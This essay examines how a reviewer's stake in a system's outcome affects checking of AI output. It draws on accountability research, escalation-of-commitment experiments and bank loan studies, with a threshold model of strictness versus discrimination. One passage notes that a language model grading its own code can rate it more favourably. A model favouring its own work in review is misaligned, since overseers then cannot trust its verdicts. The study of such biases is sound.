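# How answering for the outcome biases the review of AI systems

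## The question, and the ways a reviewer can have a stake

Organisations that use AI systems commonly have a reviewer check a system's output before it takes effect. The reviewer, who may be a person or a second AI model, passes the output, blocks it or escalates it to someone else. Quite often the reviewer also has a stake in the verdict, because they built the system or will be blamed if it fails. The question is whether such a stake makes the reviewer more lenient, makes them stricter, or changes the review in some other way.

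A software engineer has deployed a coding agent, an AI model that writes and edits code with little supervision. On Thursday the agent proposes a change to the company's payment system, which goes live only if the engineer approves it. The engineer has promised the release for Friday and will also have to answer for any payment failures over the weekend. The risk of a failure could make the engineer careful, but they could just as easily be inclined to find the change acceptable, because they chose the agent and would miss the deadline if they blocked the change.

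### Four stakes

The engineer can have a stake in the review in at least four ways. They may have helped produce the work, since the agent typed the code but the engineer wrote its instructions and perhaps sketched the design. They may also have already approved the work or something it depends on. If they approved the module that Thursday's change extends, finding a deep flaw in it now means admitting that they missed it last month, even if they wrote none of the module. Checking work that one produced or previously approved is called self-review.

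Under outcome accountability, an engineer gets credit or blame for how things turn out. Whoever takes that credit or blame is the system's owner, even if they didn't build or check any of it. For example, a product manager who cannot read code may fully own the payment system. Under process accountability, the engineer answers for how well they did the check. A colleague may open the review record the following week and ask which tests the engineer ran and why they trusted those tests, whether or not payments failed.

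Real jobs combine these stakes, but a reviewer can have one without the others. An outside auditor can answer for the quality of a check on a system they neither built nor own. A language model that grades its own code has produced the work and bears no blame if the code fails, but it can still show self-attribution bias, a tendency to rate an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. An employer can change accountability without replacing the reviewer, by changing what that reviewer answers for. Having produced the work or approved it earlier can't be undone, so an employer can remove those stakes only by picking another reviewer.

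### What accountability does to judgment

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on how accountability affects social judgments and choices. They define accountability as the expectation, stated or not, that one may have to justify one's beliefs, feelings and actions to others. Sluga, in *Hour of Judgment*, a dissertation on judgment under accountability, calls this the most often quoted definition in psychology, but points out that some definitions leave out justification and include only reward and punishment. The difference matters for the engineer, because someone whose bonus depends on the payment system staying up can be rewarded or punished without ever being asked for an explanation.

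*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes two pure forms of accountability. Under pure outcome accountability, evaluators look at whether people delivered, with minimal regard for how. Under pure process accountability, they look at how people went about the task, with minimal regard for the accuracy or quality of the result. Most workplaces mix the two. In the laboratory, experimenters often create the difference with only an instruction, telling some participants that they will have to explain how they reached a decision and others that only the result will count.

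Lerner and Tetlock's review found no single effect of accountability. Gill, Lerner and Meosky (2016), in *Reimagining accountability in K–12 education*, summarise it as showing that accountability can help or harm, depending on its type, the context and the task. For accountability to help, people need to learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion. They also need to be unsure what their audience thinks, and to believe that it is well informed, cares about accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask. Tetlock told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that they must also respect the audience and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. Under these conditions, people try to anticipate objections from someone whose views they cannot guess, so they examine the evidence more carefully.

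The engineer meets few of these conditions. They know before Thursday that they will answer for the change, but they chose the agent weeks ago and now have to defend that choice. They also know what their manager hopes to hear.

The form of accountability also matters. Gill and colleagues report that behavioural research shows few benefits from outcome accountability, but that most field studies of high-stakes school testing, a strong form of it, found gains in at least some schools, grades and subjects. Sluga reports that direct comparisons in the laboratory mostly favour process accountability, but that almost none have been independently replicated. But *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance* reports three experiments in which process accountability had an advantage in relatively simple judgment tasks but not in "configural" ones, where the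 meaning of one cue depends on the others. Code review is probably closer to the configural kind, since one line can make a harmless line elsewhere dangerous. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* found that neither form significantly improved people's moral judgments.

Patil and colleagues question more generally whether the advantage of process accountability in the laboratory carries over to companies. In most of the experiments, participants under process accountability did not know what procedure their evaluator would approve of, so they had to think about what a sensible critic might say. Companies usually publish the procedure. An engineer can then satisfy the evaluator by completing a checklist, even a bad one, so the advantage may shrink or reverse.

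This evidence is about human judgment in general and applies to AI review by analogy. *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* explicitly draws this analogy, predicting that teachers will verify AI output more carefully if they expect a competent and legitimate audience to ask about their reasoning. This prediction has not yet been tested.

### Three mechanisms

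A stake could bias a reviewer's verdict through self-justification, which means thinking mainly about why one was right. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their views on four disputed policies, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants expected to justify their views to a liberal, some to a conservative, some to a person whose views they did not know, and some to no one. Participants wrote down their thoughts either before or after committing to a position.

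The results supported all three of the researchers' predictions. People who knew the audience's views moved towards them. People who did not know those views, and had not yet taken a position, thought in more complex and self-critical ways. People who had already committed to a position, and expected to answer for it, defended it. This predicts that reviewers will be lenient towards work they produced or passed earlier. Similarly, a reviewer who rejected an earlier version may go on finding faults in it. The motive to defend an earlier decision is also a leading explanation of escalation of commitment, in which people put more into a failing course of action because they chose it. However, opinions on capital punishment are very different from defects in software, and the experiment measured how people reasoned, not whether they were correct, because the questions had no right answer.

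Self-interest can also bias a review without any self-deception, because a reviewer may judge the risk correctly and then choose what is best for the reviewer. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* describes an experiment by Pitesa and Thau in which participants made simulated investments on someone else's behalf. Those who expected to explain the expected outcome of their choice took more of the risky options that were likely to make money for themselves and lose money for the other party. Those who expected to explain their decision process behaved less selfishly. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, describe division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers manipulated the timing of shipments and paid for services in advance, so earnings rose steadily, at a cost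 to the firm as a whole. Self-interest can push a reviewer toward either blocking or passing a system, because both decisions can harm the reviewer in different ways, depending on the job.

Blame avoidance seems similar, but it is a response to how the decision will look afterwards. A reviewer who wants to avoid blame chooses whatever is easiest to defend, which may not be what is most likely right. In *Do the Right Thing*, professional staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability did not always lead them to stress the most accurate information, and could instead lead them to stress what their own constituency found acceptable. Tetlock and Mellers note a related danger among forecasters, who may move towards the consensus because they think nobody can fire all of them.

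The direction of the bias then depends on the audience. Sluga cites research on managers who must justify performance ratings to the employees they rate, and who often inflate the ratings as a result. In a company where everyone ships code once the automatic tests pass, the engineer can defend approving a change that passed its tests, even if something about it looks odd. If the company is still upset about last month's outage, the defensible choice is to block the change. The engineer can make either choice without having an opinion on whether the change is faulty.

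### Strictness and discrimination

A reviewer can make two kinds of error: a miss, which passes a faulty output, and a false alarm, which blocks a sound one. Strictness is how little suspicion the reviewer needs before blocking an output. Discrimination is how well the reviewer tells faulty outputs from sound ones, at any level of strictness. A lenient reviewer may therefore discriminate well or poorly. Greater strictness reduces misses but increases false alarms, and only better discrimination reduces both.

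Suppose 100 changes arrive and 10 of them are faulty. A strict reviewer blocks 9 of the faulty changes and 27 of the 90 sound ones. A relaxed reviewer blocks 7 of the faulty changes and 9 of the sound ones. The two may be equally skilled at telling faulty changes from sound ones, and differ only in how suspicious they must be before they block a change. This skill is usually measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random faulty item gets a worse rating than a random sound one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect reviewer scores 1. If each reviewer's suspicion follows a bell curve for sound changes and another of the same width for faulty ones, both reviewers have an AUROC of about 0.90.

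Blame tends to shift the threshold for raising an alarm. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) describe a cycle in American intelligence agencies that they call accountability ping-pong. Critics attack an agency for missing a threat, so it lowers its threshold for issuing warnings. Critics then attack the resulting false alarms, so the agency raises its threshold again, which makes another miss more likely. In the paper's signal detection terms, the agency changes its beta (strictness) but not its d prime (discrimination). Tetlock and Mellers argue that better accountability, built on open measures of accuracy, could improve discrimination. They acknowledge that their accuracy curves are speculative because nobody knows how well the agencies discriminate, so the paper provides a model of what blame does, not a measurement of it.

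If a study reports only how often reviewers with a stake block items, readers cannot tell a change in strictness from a loss of skill. Researchers also need to establish which of the blocked and passed items were faulty.

### The reviewer's own threshold

The effect of private cost on strictness follows from a short calculation. Let p be the probability, on the evidence the reviewer has, that the output is faulty. Let Cb be what it costs the reviewer personally to block sound work, and Cm what it costs the reviewer to pass faulty work. Correct verdicts cost nothing. If the reviewer blocks, the work is sound with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × Cb. If the reviewer passes the work, the expected cost is p × Cm. A self-interested reviewer therefore blocks when

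p × Cm > (1 − p) × Cb

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (Cb + Cm) > Cb, and so the rule is to block when

p > Cb / (Cb + Cm)

A reviewer whose losses match the company's, at Cb = 1 and Cm = 9, has a threshold of 1/10 and blocks anything with more than a 10% chance of a fault. If the reviewer is also responsible for the deadline, blocking sound work hurts them three times as much, so Cb = 3 and the threshold rises to 3/12, or 0.25. The threshold also rises to 0.25 if someone else is responsible for the deadline but a whole team shares the blame for failures, so that the reviewer's Cm falls to 3 while Cb stays at 1.

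For a change with a 20% chance of a fault, the company's expected loss is 1.8 if the change passes and 0.8 if it is blocked, so the company wants it blocked. The engineer who owns the deadline faces an expected loss of 1.8 for passing it and 2.4 for blocking it, and so passes it. The engineer who shares the blame faces 0.6 and 0.8, and passes it too. An observer who saw only the verdicts could not tell the two engineers apart, but they need different remedies. Moving the deadline to someone else would return the first engineer to the company's threshold, which is to block when the chance of a fault exceeds 0.10, but it would not change the second engineer's threshold.

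Assuming that correct verdicts carry no penalty understates the deadline owner's reluctance to block a release, because the release is late even when the fault was real. If the engineer bears Cb for every block, justified or not, the rule becomes p > Cb/Cm. With Cb = 3 and Cm = 9, the threshold rises to 0.33.

Making a reviewer answer for the outcome can raise the threshold, lower it or leave it unchanged, because the outcome includes both the release date and the failures. If the engineer's exposure to both triples, to Cb = 3 and Cm = 27, the threshold stays at 0.10, because it depends only on the ratio between them. If only the penalty for failures rises, to Cm = 19 with Cb = 1, the threshold falls to 0.05, which is stricter than the company wants. If only the penalty for delay rises, the engineer becomes too lenient.

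The ratio also depends on what people can observe. Reviewers have a reason to be strict because people see the failure when a faulty change goes live, but usually nobody finds out that a blocked change would have worked. They also have a reason to be lenient, because blocking a change causes a certain and immediate delay, while a failure may come months later, after so many people have worked on the code that it is hard to assign blame. I know of no general reason for one effect to outweigh the other.

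The other mechanisms act on different parts of the rule. Self-justification lowers p. If the engineer's attachment to the agent makes a 20% risk look like 8%, they will pass the change even with a threshold of 0.10. If this happens equally to every change, it looks just like lower strictness, but if it happens only to changes the engineer contributed to, it distorts the ranking of good and bad work across all changes and so reduces discrimination. Blame avoidance can also reduce discrimination by making Cm depend on the paperwork. The engineer gets little blame for a fault that passed every required test and a lot for a fault in an untested change, so they give different verdicts on two equally risky changes.

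A heavier penalty for failure could offset the engineer's optimism. With Cb = 1, raising Cm from 9 to 12 lowers the threshold to about 0.077, just enough to block a change that seems to carry an 8% risk. But the penalty may also increase the optimism. Tetlock and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision makers put the most additional resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. If reviewers respond the same way, a higher Cm lowers both the threshold and the perceived risk, and the change is blocked only if the threshold ends up below the perceived risk.

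## Staw's investment experiment and its replications

In 1976 the organisational psychologist Barry Staw published *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, the first experimental demonstration of escalation of commitment. He tested whether people put more money into a failing project when they had chosen it themselves. Language models have since faced similar choices in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), and they escalated little when they decided alone. If self-justification makes reviewers lenient towards work they have already approved, a similar effect should appear in investment experiments like Staw's.

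### The experiment

*Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) reused Staw's scenario in Polish translation. Each participant plays a senior financial officer at a large company with falling income. The directors have decided to put an extra $10 million into developing one of two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products. In one version, participants see the earnings of both divisions and choose which one gets the money. In the other, they learn that somebody else has already chosen.

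The story then moves five years ahead. Half the participants read that the funded division has become profitable while the other division still loses money, and the other half read the reverse. The company now has another $20 million, which participants divide between the two divisions. Staw measured how much of it they gave to the division that received the first $10 million. When that division was still losing money, participants gave it far more if they had picked it themselves than if someone else had.

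The inherited version helps to rule out a simpler explanation, the sunk cost fallacy, in which people let money they can no longer recover influence what they do next. The company has spent the same $10 million in both versions, so sunk cost alone would affect both groups equally.

The usual explanation is self-justification. Bad news about the division suggests that the officer who chose it made a mistake. Investing more lets that officer keep believing the choice was sound and only needs more time, while an officer who inherited the division has no mistake to justify. This account also predicts that having made the choice matters more after bad news than after good news, because success already justifies the choice. If people were just fond of whatever they had chosen, they would favour it after good news too.

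"Personal responsibility" in Staw's experiment means only having made the first investment decision. All the participants were in charge of the second investment, and Staw did not vary whether they would be blamed if it failed. The equivalent in AI review would be comparing an engineer who chose a coding agent with one who took it over from a colleague.

### The replication record

Białek and colleagues recruited 425 people and analysed the answers of 365, after removing those who finished suspiciously fast or slowly. Participants gave more money to divisions that had done well. Whether they had made the first choice themselves made no detectable difference (p = 0.83), and they did not favour a failing division because they had chosen it (p = 0.70 for the interaction). Lack of interest probably doesn't explain these null results, because only 40 people took the easy option of splitting the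 money equally, and the results were nearly identical without them.

The sample was about 50% larger than Staw's. It gave an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.26 standard deviations between people who had made the original choice and people who had inherited it. However, the most important comparison, between people who got bad news about their own choice and people who got bad news about someone else's, uses only about half the participants. The smallest difference it had an 80% chance of detecting is therefore √2 times as large, or about 0.37 standard deviations. This makes the study good evidence against a large effect but weaker evidence against a small one.

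Białek and colleagues also left out a step in which Staw had asked participants who made the first choice to write a brief justification of it. They dropped it because Staw's hypothesis does not mention it, and because explaining a choice also improves people's memory of the facts behind it. But writing the justification may be part of what commits people to the choice. In Tetlock and colleagues' experiment on disputed policies, people defended their position when they had committed to it and expected to answer for it. An engineer who wrote a memo recommending the coding agent is closer to Staw's participants than to those of Białek and colleagues.

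Other attempts have given mixed results. Białek and colleagues cite a 1994 study that found escalation in simulated managerial decisions, a 1993 study that did not find it in marketing, and a 2017 study in which German participants escalated but Chinese participants did not. In its atlas of replications, FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, lists the Polish study as a failed replication of *Knee-deep in the big muddy* and a 2022 paper by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt as mixed. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt asked whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation, which is close to asking whether a company should replace a reviewer. They found no evidence of temporal stability in the first of their two experiments. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), the most recent attempt, was preregistered and found partial support for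 Staw.

Findings on sunk costs are just as mixed. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had participants earn a lottery ticket and then offered to swap it for a plainly better one, and 23% kept the worse ticket. But Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020, discussed by Białek and colleagues) found a sunk cost effect when people answered hypothetical questions and the opposite effect when the same people made decisions in a behavioural task. Effort may also work differently from money. Bogdanov et al. (2026) note that a series of direct replications failed to reproduce an apparent sunk cost effect for mental effort. It is therefore unsafe to assume that spending a long time on a piece of work makes a reviewer go easy on it.

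### Preference, and the poker experiments

Even where escalation appears, it may come from an initial preference for the project rather than from self-justification. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey argued in 2009 that people who choose a project usually preferred it from the start, whereas people who inherit one may not have. The two groups therefore differ in their opinion of the project as well as in their responsibility for it. When the researchers controlled for initial preference, the effect of responsibility disappeared.

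For a company, the two explanations call for different remedies. If the engineer passes faulty changes to protect their pride, a reviewer who did not choose the agent should be stricter. But if the engineer sincerely thinks this kind of agent works well, a new reviewer with the same technical opinions will pass the same changes.

In *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2023) tried to separate preference from responsibility in three experiments with real money. Participants played a simplified form of poker against a computer and could see both players' cards. They paid to turn over the shared cards one at a time and could opt out at each stage to keep their remaining points. The visible cards determined the chance of losing at each stage, so the researchers could compare decisions about equally bad hands.

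In the first experiment, 51 people each played 100 rounds. In half the rounds, the computer had already paid to reveal some cards, regardless of how good the hand was. When the chance of losing was the same, participants were more likely to continue if they had made the earlier investments themselves. The gap was wider on bad hands, probably because nearly everyone continued with good ones.

Participants may have distrusted a hand that a computer had picked at random, so the second experiment, in which 49 people each played 150 rounds, added a competent adviser. A computer adviser called "Random" made the first investment in some rounds, and one called "Maximize" made it in others. Maximize invested only when winning or tying was more likely than losing, and participants knew how both advisers worked. Before the game, participants also said whether they would invest in each hand, so the researchers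 could measure their preferences.

This version has a correct answer. A player starts each round with 150 points. The first investment costs 50, so opting out afterwards leaves 100. Continuing costs the other 100 and pays 300 if the player wins. If q is the chance of losing, and ties are rare enough to ignore, continuing is worth 300 × (1 − q) on average. The player should continue when

300 × (1 − q) > 100

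which means when q is below 2/3. With an 80% chance of losing, continuing is worth only 60 points, so the player should opt out.

Participants continued least often after Random's investments, more often after Maximize's, and most often after their own. They still continued more often after their own investments than after Maximize's when the researchers controlled for preference. The third experiment, preregistered and run online with 80 people, reproduced this order. Participants in that experiment also continued more often when the game described results as losses instead of gains.

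The control for preference is imperfect because it was a yes-or-no answer to a hypothetical question, given before play began. A participant who first said no to a hand and later invested in it had presumably come to like it better, which the earlier answer does not capture. Some of the apparent effect of responsibility may therefore still be due to preference. The results also conflict with those of Negrini and colleagues, who found no effect of responsibility with real money at stake. Doerflinger and colleagues suggest that participants in that study knew too little about their first investment to judge whether it had been a good one.

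In the poker study's second experiment, the researchers found no sign that the effect of responsibility depended on the chance of losing. Participants were more willing to continue with their own hands, whether good or bad, but remained about as sensitive to the odds. A reviewer who behaved the same way would be less strict but would discriminate about as well, at least among items they had approved earlier.

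People who took over from a computer were also biased. They gave up too many good hands, even when they knew that Maximize had chosen well. A successor who blocks more than the original owner may therefore be correcting the owner's leniency, making new mistakes, or both.

### Accountability as a remedy

If self-justification causes escalation, changing what people answer for might reduce it. When a company judges managers by results, they have a reason to continue a failing project, because stopping makes the failure final. If the company instead judges the quality of their decisions, they can stop and still get credit for reading the evidence correctly.

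*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways of getting people to abandon losing projects. Participants accountable for their decision process escalated less, while those accountable for the outcome tended to escalate more. The experiment bears more directly on ownership than Staw's original one because it varied what people had to answer for.

The findings of Staw's investment experiment have not held up. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) repeated the study, matching the original materials and procedure as closely as they could, and did not find the effects. They then ran a second experiment with stronger accountability than the original. FORRT's entry on *Deescalation strategies* records the two-experiment replication as a failure and lists no other attempt. Process accountability may still improve review for other reasons, such as making the reviewer look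 at more evidence, but this experiment is a poor basis for expecting outcome accountability to make people stick with failing projects.

### The reward for persistence

Staying with a failing project can also serve a person's interests. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) tested how observers respond to people who persist. In the first experiment, 429 people read about a chief executive who had completed 90% of a product when a competitor launched a better one. Some read that the executive finished the product anyway, and others that the executive cut the company's losses. Readers rated the executive who persisted about 0.4 standard deviations higher on both integrity and benevolence. The difference in rated ability was smaller and could have been due to chance.

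The second experiment tested these opinions with money. The 602 participants could send part of a small bonus to someone who had supposedly faced the same choice. The experimenters tripled whatever they sent, and the recipient could return some of it. Participants sent 60% of the bonus to people who had persisted and 47% to people who had not. A third experiment, with 1,589 people, found some basis for this trust, since those who persisted returned 35% of the money and the others 31%.

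A manager who has publicly backed an AI system may therefore lose some trust by withdrawing it, even if withdrawal is correct. This would give the manager a reason to pass its faulty work without self-deception. But Dorison and colleagues found no evidence that people persist to win this trust. Participants in their third experiment were equally likely to persist whether or not anyone would see their choice. The researchers suggest that people may have absorbed others' expectations so thoroughly that being watched makes no difference. It is also possible that reputation did not influence the choice.

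### From investing to reviewing

The investment experiments support only part of the claim that owners review leniently. The poker results make it plausible that people favour courses of action they chose, but results from Staw's own scenario are too mixed to estimate the effect's size reliably. The experiments are weaker evidence about the effect of being blamed for the outcome, because the replication of Simonson and Staw failed and most of the other experiments varied only who had made the earlier choice.

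Investing and reviewing are also different tasks. An officer can know that a division is failing and still fund it, perhaps because it needs the money more or because closing it would look disloyal. In the notation of the reviewer's threshold, this officer has an accurate p but different costs. A reviewer who calls faulty work sound has either misjudged the work or misreported it. Some jobs combine the two tasks, as when a loan officer grades a loan and decides whether to lend more.

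Staw's participants also received the bad news in plain figures, while a code reviewer usually has to find the fault. A stake in the outcome could do most of its harm during that search, by making the reviewer search less or look only for reassuring evidence. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) tested for biased search in three experiments on escalation, including a direct replication of a widely cited 1987 study that had reported it, and found no bias in what people searched for. This is mildly reassuring, but searching business information is much easier than finding a subtle defect in a program.

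Performance appraisal comes closer to review, because the supervisor judges the quality of someone's work. *Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Angelovski, Brandts and Solà, 2015) describes a 1988 field study by Schoorman, in which supervisors at a large public sector organisation rated their employees. Supervisors who had taken part in hiring an employee and agreed with the decision gave higher ratings than supervisors who had taken no part. Those who had taken part but disagreed gave lower ratings, although this effect was weaker.

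Schoorman had no independent measure of the employees' performance, so the higher ratings from supervisors who had supported a candidate may have been partly deserved. An earlier classroom experiment by Bazerman, Beekun and Schoorman (1982) avoided this problem by giving all participants the same invented performance data. Participants who had promoted a store manager themselves later recommended larger pay rises and forecast higher sales than participants who evaluated a manager someone else had promoted. However, their ratings had no real consequences.

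Angelovski and colleagues added real payments and independent grading. In their experiment, 120 students acted as managers. Each read personality questionnaires from six candidates and recommended one for hiring. Each manager then received that person, a candidate they had not recommended, and a third employee who had been there from the start. The employees answered two open questions about a business case. The manager graded the answers from 0 to 100, knowing who had written each one. Three outside experts also graded them, without knowing who the writers were. Managers received a fixed fee in the baseline version, while in another version their pay rose with the experts' grades for their team.

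| Employee | Fixed fee: manager's grade | Fixed fee: experts' grade | Pay tied to results: manager's grade | Pay tied to results: experts' grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended by the manager | 72.0 | 56.0 | 67.3 | 62.1 |
| There from the start | 65.0 | 59.9 | 69.2 | 60.3 |
| Not recommended | 62.3 | 56.2 | 57.8 | 60.0 |

Managers paid a fixed fee graded the employees they had picked 16 points higher than the experts did, but graded the other employees only 5 or 6 points higher. When their pay depended on results, managers no longer significantly favoured their own picks, but they graded the people they had passed over more harshly relative to the rest of the team. This suggests that answering for the outcome can remove leniency towards one's own choices but leave a bias against the alternatives. An engineer who answers for an AI agent's results might fairly review the agent they chose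 but be unfair to the one a colleague had preferred.

The evidence for this shift is weak. Each version had only 30 managers, and the harshness in the results-based version narrowly missed the usual standard of significance even on a one-sided test (p-value 0.064). Angelovski and colleagues also tested each version separately, so the evidence that leniency disappeared is only that it was significant in one version and not in the other, which is weaker than a direct comparison. But the pattern recurred when they paid managers to match the experts' grades. These managers did not significantly favour their own picks and were clearly harsher on the people they had passed over (p-value 0.010). In a further version, managers answered the case questions themselves before grading. Those who did best showed the most bias, so expertise may not protect a reviewer from it.

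The bias also appeared in people who had made no choice. In each team, the employee who had been there from the start also graded the two newcomers. In the first three versions, these employees favoured the manager's pick over the person the manager had passed over. The grades affected nobody's pay, so they had little to gain from agreeing with the manager. The bias was absent only in the version that paid managers for accuracy, and Angelovski and colleagues could not explain why. If colleagues review AI systems in the same way, a company may get a more independent check of the engineer's agent by not telling the colleague who chose it.

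## Bank loans reviewed by their makers and by successors

Bank lending is a better test of self-review than the investment experiments because the people who grant a loan often also judge whether it has gone bad. A loan officer who recommended lending to a factory may rate that factory's credit every month, while senior managers estimate the bank's total loan losses. Borrowers then repay or default, so researchers can compare these judgments with what happened. This evidence is about human reviewers and applies to AI only by analogy.

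Managers record their verdicts on loans in the accounts, as provisions and write-offs. A provision is money the bank sets aside out of current profit to cover losses it expects. A write-off removes a loan from the books when the bank gives up on it. According to the American bank regulator OCC (2001), there is no "right" number for a provision, only a reasonable range. A manager's own interests can therefore influence the figure.

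A bank's provision for loan losses can turn out too small even if the reviewer was not lenient. Furlong and Knight (2010), in *Loss Provisions and Bank Charge-offs in the Financial Crisis*, link much of American banks' low provisioning before the crisis to an extraordinary fall in property values. A reviewer with no stake in the loans would probably have set aside too little as well. To detect leniency, it is therefore more useful to compare how reviewers with and without a stake judge similar loans.

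### Provisions after a change of managers

Two decades after his investment experiment, Staw looked for escalation in real banks. In *Escalation at the credit window*, Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 California banks over nine years. They expected banks to become less committed to problem loans when senior managers left, and turnover predicted both provisions and write-offs. Provisions and write-offs did not predict turnover, which counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that managers lost their jobs because of bad loans.

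However, that check could use only losses already in the accounts. *Turnover by Non-CEO Executives in Top Management Teams and Escalation of Commitment* (Chulkov, 2024) describes how top managers may conceal earlier errors, keep investing in them and leave before the outcome is known. Turnover would then come before the provisions even though hidden losses had caused both. A board might also replace the managers and order a clean-up at the same time.

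The accounts also can't establish motives. Quartz's *In the office ego is your biggest enemy* attributes the result to the new managers having no egos to protect. It may also be that the old loans didn't threaten their careers, or that they exaggerated the problems they inherited.

### Officers who expected a successor

*Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) used much more detailed data, covering 100 loan officers and 1,248 small and medium-sized firms at a multinational bank in Argentina. Each officer recommended how much to lend to a firm and rated its risk every month. Officers gave the safest firms a 1, could choose 2 or 3 for riskier firms, and had to give firms in default a 4 or 5. The officers' expected bonuses grew with the revenue from their firms, but their contracts did not reward accurate ratings.

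The bank recommended that no officer keep a firm for more than three years. It did not always follow this rule, but a pairing that reached 34 months had a 58% chance of ending within the next three months. The timing depended on when the pairing had begun, not on how the firm was doing. The researchers could also see how other banks rated the same firms, so they could separate changes in an officer's reporting from changes in a firm's health.

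The ratings became worse at predicting default over the first two years and then recovered. At the end of the first year, firms rated 2 were about 20 percentage points more likely to default within 12 months than firms rated 1, after controlling for other banks' ratings. By the end of the second year, this difference had disappeared. It returned in the third year and reached about 28 points when a handover was likely.

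Over the first two years, the officers' ratings also became more favourable relative to those of other banks. In the year before the likely handover, they became less favourable by about 0.12 standard deviations. The officers therefore became both stricter and better at telling risky firms from safe ones. They had earlier been giving good ratings to particular firms that were likely to default. If they had been equally generous to every firm, a rating of 2 would still have signalled more risk than a rating of 1.

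Officers who ended up keeping their firms showed the same pattern before the three-year mark, so expecting a handover was enough to change their reports. A second rating, which a computer calculated from financial data the officers collected, showed no such pattern. Hertzberg and colleagues infer that the officers kept gathering information but withheld some of the bad news. This looks less like self-justification than misreporting by reviewers who had a fairly accurate idea of the risk.

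### Why the expectation works

The researchers explain this with a model in which the bank uses an officer's reports to judge the officer. Bad news about a loan suggests that the officer lends poorly, but reporting it shows that the officer can spot trouble. If the bank learns more about the officer's ability from how the loan is doing than from the officer spotting a problem, an officer who expects no further check will hide the problem.

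A simplified version with invented numbers shows how a successor changes this. Suppose half of all officers are skilled. A skilled officer's loans are bad 20% of the time and an unskilled officer's 80% of the time. When a loan is bad, a skilled officer notices with probability 0.75 and an unskilled one with probability 0.25. A skilled officer therefore makes a bad loan and notices it with probability 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15, and an unskilled officer with probability 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20. If an officer reports a bad loan, the bank's estimate of the chance that the officer is skilled becomes

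0.15 / (0.15 + 0.20) ≈ 43%

If the officer stays silent and nobody else will look at the loan, the bank's estimate is about 52%, assuming the bank takes silence to mean the officer noticed nothing. Silence is therefore better for the officer's reputation.

Now suppose a successor will check the loan and has a 50% chance of noticing the problem. If the first officer stays silent and the successor reports it, the bank concludes that the first officer both made a bad loan and missed the problem, and its estimate of the officer falls to about 8%. If the successor finds nothing, the estimate rises to about 62%. Staying silent now leads to an average estimate of 35%, which is lower than the 43% from reporting the problem, so the officer reports it.

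The officers' careers fit this account. As signs of an officer's reputation, Hertzberg and colleagues used the number of firms and the amount of debt the officer managed. Officers who downgraded a firm shortly before a likely handover later managed fewer firms. When a successor exposed the problem instead, the damage to the original officer was roughly two to four and a half times as large, depending on the measure and the controls. New officers who downgraded a firm soon after taking over suffered no detectable damage.

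The rating pattern was also stronger where officers had arranged more new lending to the firm. It did not appear among the oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were presumably more settled. Both findings fit the idea that officers were concerned about their careers, although officers of different ages may have handled loans to different kinds of firms.

An expected check can also backfire. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), in *Banking on commitment*, found that closer monitoring and changing the lender both reduced escalation, but that some lenders, to avoid the intervention, resisted downgrading borrowers and became more committed to them. If a downgrade triggers outside scrutiny, a lender can avoid that scrutiny by keeping the rating good. A handover on a fixed date removes this option because it happens regardless of the rating.

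A stake in the outcome can also strengthen checking. Guettler studied another international bank, which rewarded loan officers for volume and penalised them for poor performance, and found that officers at risk of losing their bonuses monitored borrowers more. The same stake can still make someone less willing to report the trouble they find.

### Bank chiefs who left at sixty

The California study could not fully rule out that hidden bad results had caused the turnover. Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri (2019), in *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, avoided this problem by studying government-owned banks in India, whose chiefs had to retire at 60. Their data covered 79 handovers at 21 banks between 2002 and 2013. The banks' results did not predict when a chief would leave. Outgoing chiefs had no say in choosing their successors, who learned of their appointment only about a month in advance.

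The researchers compared each bank's first quarter under a new chief with its other quarters, and with other government-owned banks at the same time. Provisions rose in that first quarter only, by 1.1 percentage points of income from an average of about 13%. The previous chiefs left because they had reached retirement age, so bad results are unlikely to explain the rise.

But the retirement rule does not show whether the new chiefs were right. Sarkar and colleagues argue that they were, at least in part, because provisions in a new chief's first quarter had a more positive relationship with bad loans in the next quarter. Their estimates are less convincing than this suggests. In other quarters, the relationship was slightly negative, with a coefficient of −0.022 after controlling for current profits and bad loans. In a new chief's first quarter, the coefficient was 0.023 higher, or about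 zero, so the new chiefs' provisions hardly predicted future bad loans.

Other results suggest that new chiefs were cautious about lending in general. Lending was about 7% lower over a new chief's first year, but new chiefs were no more likely than usual to drop loss-making firms or long-standing borrowers, the groups a predecessor was most likely to have propped up. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that new chiefs know little about the loans they inherit and protect themselves from unpleasant surprises. As reviewers, they became stricter without clearly getting better at telling good loans from bad.

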